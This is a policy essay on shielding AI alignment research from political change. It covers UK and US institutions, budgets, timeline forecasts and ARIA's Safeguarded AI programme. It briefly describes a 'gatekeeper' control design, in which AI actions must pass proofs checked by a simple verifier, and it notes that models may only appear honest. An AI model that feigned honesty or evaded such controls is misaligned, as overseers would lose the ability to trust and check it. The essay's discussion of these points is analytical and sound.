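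The political scientist Terry Moe (1989) explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* why politicians design agencies that they cannot fully control. They may lose power, and their opponents would then inherit the agencies they built. So they write detailed rules, create independent boards and leave decisions to professionals. These constraints also bind the politicians who created them, so a minister who has made AISI independent can no longer order it to drop its other work and test a model that worries the prime minister.

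By a rough calculation, whether a minister should give up daily control of a programme to protect it depends on how likely their party is to lose the next election. Suppose a rival government would end an unprotected programme with 60% probability and a protected one with 30%, while the present government would always keep it. Suppose also that losing daily control makes the programme 20% less useful to the minister. If the party has a 50% chance of losing, the unprotected programme is worth 0.70 of its full value and the protected one 0.68, so protection is not quite worth it. If the chance of losing is 80%, the values are 0.52 and 0.61, so protection is worth it.

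On these numbers, a minister should want insulation only when defeat is more likely than not. By then the government may be short of votes or parliamentary time. Labour had plenty of both when it came to power in July 2024 with a majority of more than 170 seats, but it had little reason to seek insulation quickly.

Moe also argued that in the United States, a bill to create an agency usually needs support from people who would prefer that the agency did not exist, and that they bargain for one they can obstruct. His example was the workplace safety law of 1970. Trade unions wanted the Labor Department to run everything, but business groups did not trust it. Congress let the department write and enforce the rules but gave appeals to a separate commission and research to a new institute in the health department. The institute, NIOSH, still exists, but in April 2025 the health department sent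 dismissal notices to most of its staff. It later withdrew many of the notices.

Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, argued that British-style systems avoid much of the bargaining over an agency's design because a government with a majority can create the agency it wants. But the next majority can undo it just as easily, so formal protections give the agency less security.

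### What an act of Parliament adds

No British Parliament can bind a later one. In 2011 Parliament required the support of two-thirds of MPs for most early elections. In 2019 the government could not get two-thirds, so it called an election through a short act, which needed only a simple majority.

A spending target can be weaker still, even when it is law. A 2015 UK act required ministers to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. They were able to cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the act, because a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament.

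A body created by statute is harder to end because ministers normally need another act to abolish it, which uses up debating time and gives opponents in both houses a chance to object. AISI has no such protection. When Kyle changed its name in February 2025, he simply announced, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. If an act had listed the functions in the founding plan, Kyle would probably have needed an amendment to drop the work on bias.

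Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving the agency (ARIA) until February 2032, ten years after the act passed. After that, they can dissolve it by regulations. The act also lets ARIA give weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. That would suit alignment research, where a failed proof can be a useful result. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to produce mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

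But the act does not guarantee ARIA any money. It lets the minister make grants and attach conditions to them. A hostile government could leave the agency legally intact until 2032 but give it nothing to spend, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment.

In October 2025, DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £220 million the next year, £300 million in each of the following two years and £400 million in 2029/30. It also said it would look for chances to give the agency more. Over the same years, AISI's planned budget fell by 9% and then stayed level. While ministers still support ARIA, it is hard to tell whether its statute protected its budget or they simply liked the agency.

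Legislation is also slow. The government announced ARIA's funding in March 2020, introduced a bill a year later and opened the agency in January 2023. Dominic Cummings, the adviser who had pushed hardest for it, left government before the bill appeared. The plan survived his departure, and the agency has since survived a change of governing party, but an alignment team on the same timetable would wait nearly three years for legal protection.

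The Haldane principle, under which researchers rather than ministers choose research projects, became law in the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. When ministers fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, they must have regard to the idea that decisions on individual proposals are best made after an assessment of their quality and likely impact. The duty to "have regard" is fairly weak, and it covers individual proposals rather than whole subjects. Picking the winner between two rival debate projects would go against the principle, but telling the agency to spend less on AI safety and more on AI for factories probably would not. The duty does not cover AISI, because AISI is part of a department.

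### Why a four-year budget is not four years of money

A spending review is an agreement between the Treasury and a department, and neither can enforce it in court. Parliament must still approve the money every year. The Treasury planned to hold a review every two years, with the next due in 2027, so ministers will have a chance to change the later figures before departments spend the money.

A department may also lose any money it has not spent by the end of the financial year on 31 March, unless the Treasury agrees to move it into the next year. DSIT's plan to shift money between years would ease this problem, but an official who can carry money forward for a late alignment project can also move it to another programme if the project looks slow.

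Multi-year budget figures still let managers offer longer appointments, and a minister who cuts a published figure has to explain the cut. They protect a programme best when nobody has thought about it and officials carry on with last year's plan, but they do little to stop a minister who has decided to end it.

### How AISI's promised statute lapsed

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, included a similar commitment, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). By September, the Tony Blair Institute noted, the press was reporting that the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

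Including rules for AI companies in the same bill probably doomed the effort to secure AISI. Hardly anyone objected to securing AISI, but the rules were contentious, especially after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new American administration. In June The Guardian reported that ministers now preferred a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant a further delay of at least a year.

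Later questions in Parliament mixed up a statutory footing with statutory powers. A footing would give AISI legal existence and listed duties, while powers would let it compel companies to act. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The technology minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described AISI as committed to rigorous research on emerging risks.

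These answers about regulation are reasonable, but they are irrelevant to whether AISI should be harder to abolish. The Tony Blair Institute had recommended giving AISI a statutory footing without regulatory powers, because companies might trust it less if it became a regulator. The institute suggested using the National Data Guardian as a model. This official advises on the use of health records and has a statutory role independent of the health department, but no regulatory powers.

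By October 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to regulate some AI harms, mainly those involving illegal AI-generated content, but according to Rough it had not used them. That month Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Narayan, the AI minister, was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a leading model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law. Even if Narayan was right, his argument was about companies and had no bearing on AISI's own status.

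Pressure for a law has come mostly from people worried about weak regulation. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release.

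The ten gaps do not include AISI's lack of a statute or of a secure long-term research programme. The committee wrote that AISI's voluntary access to models and its supply of talented staff "must be protected and strengthened for the future". But even if ministers accepted a recommendation on every gap and gave a regulator strong powers over companies, AISI's alignment team could remain as easy to disband as before. Governments usually reply to such reports within two months, so an answer is due in January 2027.

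### Permission and money in the American bill

The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise spending on CAISI but would not supply the money. Sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, it would also write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre has already changed its name twice without a vote in Congress, most recently after an order that Trump signed on 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented that order as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

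According to the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which members amended further before they voted, the bill would:

- authorise $20 million a year for the financial years 2027 to 2032;
- let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 specialists at higher pay, capped at the vice-president's salary;
- leave it to the director whether to publish evaluations;
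- deny the director any power to regulate;
- end the centre's legal basis five years after enactment.

The last of these fits poorly with the first. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the centre's legal basis would end three months into the 2032 financial year, and there would be nothing to spend most of that year's authorised money on.

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for CAISI for 2026, according to Roll Call. An authorisation of $20 million would double the centre's budget only if a different set of committees agreed to provide the money every year. They often provide less than the authorised amount. In 2022 Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for the 2024 financial year, but it later appropriated about $9.1 billion, or 58%. At the same ratio, CAISI would get $11.6 million.

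The words "up to" also matter because they let the department spend less on the centre without breaking the law. Even a firm appropriation may not reach its recipients. In August 2025 the Trump administration told Congress it wanted to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the financial year that most of the money would expire before Congress acted. The Supreme Court let it withhold the money while a lawsuit continued.

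Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. An amendment to remove the limit on specialists was also withdrawn. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill". This is roughly the bargaining Moe described, although members' doubts about cost may explain the limits as much as anyone's wish for a weak centre. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much money CAISI needed.

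The bill does not list alignment among the centre's duties. Under the bill, the centre should help NIST develop standards on interpretability and robustness, and the director could take any other action needed for the centre's broad activities, which include measuring AI risks. The director could therefore lawfully start an alignment programme or ignore the subject, depending on how sympathetic they were to it.

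The bill has not become law. Its latest recorded action is the committee's 29–0 vote, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates the vote to 25 June. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could still attach it to a larger bill, since the 2020 law it would amend passed as part of an annual defence bill.

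The House Science Committee approved an earlier bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), in September 2024 with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it went no further. Had it passed, Trump's officials would have inherited a centre with legal duties, though they could still have dismissed nearly all its staff, who were on probation. A competing bill from 2026, H.R. 8516, would make even the centre's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

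### Directors and staff

A fixed term may not protect a director who has to defend slow research, because it often sets only the latest date of departure. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a poor jobs report, even though the post has a four-year term and the bureau only collects and publishes figures. In Britain, ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority in January 2025, well before the end of a five-year term, because they wanted the regulator to do more for growth.

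American law used to allow a firmer commitment. After the Supreme Court decided *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concluded that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The same day the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which no AI institute has.

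The ruling does not affect CAISI as it stands, because its director never had protection from removal. Burns lost the job after four days in April, more than two months before the Court ruled. Obernolte's bill would not help, since it gives the director neither a fixed term nor protection from removal.

The ruling restricts what Congress could create later. If Congress turned CAISI into an independent commission that licensed AI models, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. It is less clear whether he could do so if the commission only did research, because the majority relied on the Federal Trade Commission's powers to make rules, judge cases and sue, and declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress might also try to protect a director appointed by the commerce secretary, since older cases allow some limits on removing such "inferior officers" and the Court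 left that question open too. A lawyer could defend either design, but a researcher deciding whether to move to Washington would be unwise to rely on one.

Ordinary staff who are past probation have more formal protection, but an agency can still abolish their posts. Under an April 2025 order from the Trump administration, a new employee's job now ends with the probationary period unless the agency certifies that keeping the person would serve the public interest.

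The administration has also revived a plan from 2020, then called Schedule F, to make some career officials easier to dismiss. The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026 and had estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. The president must still order each group of posts into the new category, which is meant for jobs that influence policy. *Slaughter* did not decide whether such reclassification is lawful, though the Congressional Research Service noted that the ruling may affect civil service protections.

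Someone who writes tests at CAISI probably falls outside the category, but the people who choose what to test and brief the White House on the results are closer to it. It will be easier to argue that their posts influence policy if the informal reporting to a White House office, which ABC News described in November, continues.

One way to avoid these problems is to employ the researchers outside the civil service. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, so the scientists work for a university and a president cannot dismiss them. But NASA still funds the laboratory. In February 2024 the laboratory laid off about 530 people, 8% of its staff, because it expected Congress to cut its budget.

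### Grants, endowments and treaties

A research group with a signed grant can sue if the government cancels it, which an internal team cannot do, but the remedy may be of little use. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that scientists seeking to reverse the cancellation of NIH grants would probably have to go to a court that handles contract claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant. If a group wins three years later, the money may come after the people who would have done the work have left.

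Money is safer once it has left the government. In 1998 Parliament created NESTA, a body to support science, technology and the arts, and gave it an endowment from the National Lottery. After the 2010 election the coalition decided that NESTA should no longer be a public body. Because it had its own money, it could become an independent charity, Nesta, in 2012. The endowment kept the organisation going but did less to protect its original agenda, which its managers have since changed.

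An endowment of £30 million could fund a small alignment team for ten years, before interest and inflation. Eight people at £150,000 each would cost £1.2 million a year, leaving £1.8 million a year for computing. The £30 million is a quarter of the extra money that the Treasury announced for AISI in October 2026. However, British spending rules discourage departments from paying grants before the recipient needs the money, so the Treasury would have to make an exception. The trustees would also need good judgement, because nobody could easily correct them.

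Treaties mainly delay a government's withdrawal from a commitment. The United States announced in July 2025 that it was leaving UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, but under the agency's rules it remains a member until the end of December 2026. A delay of seventeen months would give an alignment project time to finish a set of experiments and look for other funders. The international network of AI institutes is not based on a treaty. The Commons committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, but a convention could set rules for companies without committing states to fund any research.

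These laws and budget rules protect organisations much better than they protect teams or research agendas. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume a government that respects its own courts.

| Instrument | Organisation | Remit | Team | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Strong | Strong if the law lists duties | Weak | Weak |
| Arm's-length status | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, if money continues |
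| Fixed term for the director | None | None | Weak, and only for the director | Weak |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None | Moderate for individuals, weak if posts go | Weak |
| Multi-year budget | Moderate | None | Moderate | Moderate |
| Signed grant or contract | None | Moderate until it ends | Moderate until it ends | Moderate until it ends |
| Endowment outside government | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Depends on the trustees |
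| Treaty | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |

### The case against insulation

Many people think that governments should not try to bind their successors on research at all. The public pays for the work, and voters can remove a minister but not a board of trustees. If a party wins an election after promising to move AI research money into hospitals, its supporters will reasonably resent hearing that the last government has already committed the money. The Commons committee values AISI highly, yet it wrote that decisions about acceptable risks "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

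Defenders of insulation usually answer that ministers should choose the goals and researchers the methods. An elected government should decide how much risk from AI the country will accept, but it has no special insight into whether a proof about debate needs another year. This division works well unless a minister decides that alignment itself is the wrong goal. The Haldane principle would leave that choice to the minister, so people who want protection against it are asking for more than scientific freedom. They have to argue that alignment is important enough to limit what the next government can do, which is the argument supporters of independent central banks make about controlling inflation.

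It is less clear that insulation makes a body less accountable. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting request. AISI was then part of a department, so ministers' control had not made it respond promptly to Parliament. A statute could require more openness. Obernolte's bill would make the commerce secretary send Congress a yearly report with CAISI's budget, goals and measures of success. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to publish more about its funding once it had a statutory footing.

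A more serious worry is that protected research agendas become outdated. If Parliament had written AISI's founding plan into law in November 2023, the law would have secured work on bias but given no separate place to alignment. A law passed today might just as easily protect research on debate for ten years when a better alignment method was about to appear. Obernolte's bill names seven kinds of attack on AI systems for the centre to work on, and some may seem dated by 2031.

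The usual remedy is to keep the statute broad and leave the details to the institute. The Tony Blair Institute gave similar advice for an AI bill. But a broad remit is also easier for a minister to reinterpret. Another remedy is an expiry date, but this means supporters have to pass a law to keep the body, instead of opponents having to pass one to end it, and most American bills fail. Expired programmes do often continue, since Congress appropriated more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorisations had run out, but few researchers would want to depend on that. ARIA's act avoids the problem by setting a date before which ministers cannot close the agency and letting it continue after that date unless they act.

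The last objection is that an institute kept at a distance from politicians gets less money and influence. The science department had planned no growth in AISI's budget, but within about three months of announcing the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the government promised it a large increase. AISI's directors could write to the prime minister and hear MPs discuss the letter the next day. In Washington, some people argue that a closer relationship with the president might bring CAISI more prominence and funding, according to the report that ABC News carried. A board of independent scientists with a ten-year charter might have waited much longer for that kind of funding or attention.

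AISI owes some of its influence to the AI incidents of 2026, which would have alarmed ministers wherever in government the institute sat. That influence also depends on who is in office. Britain has had three prime ministers since AISI opened, and a body that relies on the prime minister's interest has to win it again each time. Evaluators probably have to accept that, because their findings are useful only if somebody in power reads them quickly. Theorists working on debate benefit less from being close to the prime minister, and a successor with different priorities would disrupt their work more.

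## Whether AI progress or the electoral calendar sets the shorter deadline

Protecting a five-year alignment programme from politicians is worthwhile only if its results will still be useful in five years. If AI systems that people cannot reliably oversee arrive within three years, the programme will finish too late even if every minister supports it. On this view, governments should prioritise quick results over continuity.

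A short deadline makes every interruption more harmful. A year lost to a reorganisation is 5% of the available time if the deadline is 20 years away, but a third of it if the deadline is three years away. American stem cell researchers lost almost three years' worth of output after 2001 and still recovered, whereas an alignment team with only three years to work would have no time to recover from a loss that size.

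The first argument is mainly a reason not to start slow projects now, while the second is a reason to protect projects already under way that could finish in time.

### What the forecasts predict

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Anthropic had named an earlier date in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical of that forecast.

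*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates, based on a poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2025) | Intellectual abilities at least equal to Nobel winners' in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
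| Legg | Roughly, the thinking tasks that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters | Outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

Much of the gap comes from how the milestones are defined. The institute's milestone requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation, whereas Legg's requires only what people can typically do. The two late medians are also conditional on the milestone coming this century, so they leave out the chance that it comes later or never.

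The deadline for alignment research is when developers begin to rely on systems whose work people cannot check, and none of these dates is quite that. It could happen first in AI research, long before AI outperforms the best lawyers and teachers, so alignment researchers may not have until 2050 even if that median is right. A system could also meet Legg's definition and still be fairly easy to oversee.

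Expert opinion can change faster than a yearly budget. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later, as 80,000 Hours recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

### The dates side by side

| Date | Event | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Legg's 65% estimate | 12 |
| October 2028 to October 2029 | Hassabis's estimate | 22 to 34 |
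| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | 23 |
| March 2029 | An average Alignment Project grant starting now would run out, if it paid for two researchers | 27 |
| August 2029 | Latest date for a UK general election | 32 |
| March 2030 | End of current UK spending plans | 39 |
| End of 2031 | End of a five-year programme starting now | 60 |
| 2047 and 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute medians | About 240 to 280 |

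On Hassabis's estimate, AGI would arrive at about the same time as the next American and British elections. A five-year programme starting now would finish more than two years after AGI and both elections. If Legg is right, AI progress will probably set the earlier deadline. If the institute's medians are a better guide, the electoral calendar clearly sets it, because the United States would hold six presidential elections before 2050 and Britain at least four general elections. A government would then have time for four consecutive five-year programmes, but it would have to sustain each one through at least one election.

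Governments and companies could also postpone the technological deadline by slowing AI development. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (September 2026), Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would make long programmes more useful and political continuity therefore more important.

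### Whether AI could fit five years of research into one term

AI is already speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their skills were uneven, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. They failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

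METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

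The result surprised some specialists. In August 2025, the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* had suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on projects lasting months "in under a decade". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

If AI progress has doubled, the people doing the research must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The calculation has three steps:

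- A model's capabilities depend on computing power and on how efficiently researchers' methods use it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
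- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

By the same square-root rule, making alignment researchers ten times as productive would make their research only about three times as fast. Some of the work would not speed up at all. Suppose a five-year programme spends three years on coding, proofs and experiments, and two years on choosing problems, waiting for access to new models and having people check the conclusions. If AI made the first kind of work three times as fast, it would take one year instead of three. The second kind would still take two years, so the whole programme would take three.

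A three-year programme is shorter than one American presidential term or a full British Parliament, so it could finish before the next election if it began just after one. If it began in January 2027, however, it would end in December 2029, after both countries' next elections.

Finishing sooner would not necessarily help the team keep up with AI. If capabilities advance twice as fast, three years bring as much change as six did before. Even if the team finished in three years instead of the planned five, it would face more advanced systems than it would have after five years at the old pace.

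The speed-up may be smaller in alignment than in the work METR measured. Much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. Some alignment work is like this, such as a proof about debate, but it is usually hard to tell whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at appearing honest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with companies' data on real research. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google observed. Even so, the agents' success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks has doubled in seven months.

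Alignment researchers also have reason to be careful with AI assistance, because they would be relying on systems whose reliability they are trying to establish. Proofs are the best exception, because researchers can check them with a small, trusted program and don't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

Government teams may get less of the speed-up than companies do. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Eight government researchers using that much for 220 working days a year would spend about $4.2 million, or 42% of CAISI's annual budget. They would probably also use released models, while company researchers use stronger ones.

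### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has had much better political protection than AISI, but AI progress has still forced it to change its plans. It belongs to ARIA, the research agency that ministers cannot dissolve before 2032. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027.

Its first director, David Dalrymple, argued in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) that testing gives little assurance about a model, because testers can try only some of the situations it will meet. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit. For an electricity grid, it might work like this:

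1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and define the harms to avoid, such as a blackout.
2. A powerful AI system designs a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the chance of those harms is low enough.
3. A much simpler program, which people can verify, checks the proof.
4. If the guarantee fails while the controller is running, a more cautious backup takes over.

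The guarantee holds only if the mathematical model describes the real grid well enough, so people still have to check the model.

Dalrymple expected ARIA's research to create new options for safety in three to ten years. The larger hope was that countries and companies might agree to use very advanced AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed the approach could make AI safe within 15 years and cover its costs in the meantime.

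ARIA divided the programme into three parts and planned to fund them in phases. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) advertised the first theory grants, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, set out the machine-learning phases.

| Part | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | 10 to 16 theory grants, worth up to £3.5 million in the first year; finished software by September 2027 | Continued, with more money and a wider scope |
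| Machine learning | £1 million for up to five teams to write proposals in 2025, then £18 million for one organisation in 2026 and 2027 | ARIA cancelled the £18 million award and moved the money to tools |
| Applications | Small early projects, then products in two to four fields by the end of 2027 | ARIA let the early projects finish, cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

The cancelled £18 million award was 30% of the budget. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. The award would have paid a team to develop abilities that general-purpose models now seemed likely to acquire "by default". Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive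 agreed during a call.

ARIA's call for proposals had asked applicants to predict how general AI progress would affect their results, and had warned that ARIA might fund nobody. By May 2026 the decision looked sound. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, the next director, Nora Ammann, cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

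ARIA changed its applications plan for a related reason. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but rapid progress had disproved this, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because AI was making attacks easier and partly because software projects produce results sooner than power grid projects.

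The programme also changed directors in 2026, as ARIA intended. ARIA (2026) limits its directors' terms so that they cut projects that are not working. Dalrymple stayed as an adviser after almost three years in charge, and Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, so ARIA kept much of their knowledge.

AI progress led ARIA to change the programme's plan 21 months after the plan's publication. A new party took office in the programme's first months, and two years later the government announced the break-up of the programme's sponsoring department, but ARIA mentioned neither among its reasons for the change.

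Political protection was still useful because it let ARIA's managers move £18 million quickly without waiting for a minister. But if the law had protected the 2024 research agenda as well as the agency, ARIA might have had to spend the money on abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway.

The theory grants continued with their contracts and objectives unchanged. Better AI made the machine-learning team largely redundant, but it makes the theory work more useful because there are more proofs to check. Alignment research may divide in a similar way. A theorem about debate should stay useful for a long time, while a tool built around one generation of models could be obsolete before its grant ends.

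### Dividing a budget between one-year and five-year work

Suppose a government must decide how much of its alignment budget to commit to one-year projects and how much to five-year projects. Assume that:

- five-year work is worth three times as much as one-year work for the same money, if it finishes before the AI deadline;
- each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that doubling its budget raises its value by 41% (a square-root rule);
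- politics ends 15% of projects each year, which gives a one-year project an 85% chance of surviving and a five-year project a 44% chance.

Suppose a short forecast puts the chance that the AI deadline is more than one year away at 90%, and more than five years away at 20%. The expected value of one-year work is then 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.77, and that of five-year work is 0.20 × 0.44 × 3, or 0.26. With square-root returns, the best ratio of spending is the square of the ratio of these values, so the government should spend about 12p on five-year work for every £1 on one-year work. Five-year work would then receive 11% of the total.

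The table shows the same calculation for a long forecast, for a government that thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and for a lower political risk.

| Forecast | Deadline over one year away | Deadline over five years away | Share for five-year work, 15% political risk | Share with 5% political risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 20% | 11% | 23% |
| Equal chance of each | 94.5% | 55% | 45% | 67% |
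| Long | 99% | 90% | 67% | 83% |

In this example, the forecast affects the share for five-year work more than political risk does. Going from the short forecast to the long one raises the share by 56 percentage points, while cutting political risk by two-thirds raises it by 12 to 22 points. That cut adds the most points for the government that is unsure which forecast to believe, as most governments probably are.

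The result also depends heavily on the assumed value of five-year work. If it were worth no more than one-year work, its best share under the long forecast and the higher political risk would fall from 67% to 18%.

In this example, shortening the research would raise the share for five-year work almost as much as moving from the short forecast to the long one, and much more than cutting the political risk. Suppose AI assistance let a team finish the five-year work in two and a half years, and the short forecast gave a 50% chance that the deadline was further away than that. With the 15% political risk, the best share would rise from 11% to 63%. A government that expects AI to advance quickly therefore has good reason to pay for its alignment researchers' computing power and access to the newest models, even if it can do little about the next election.
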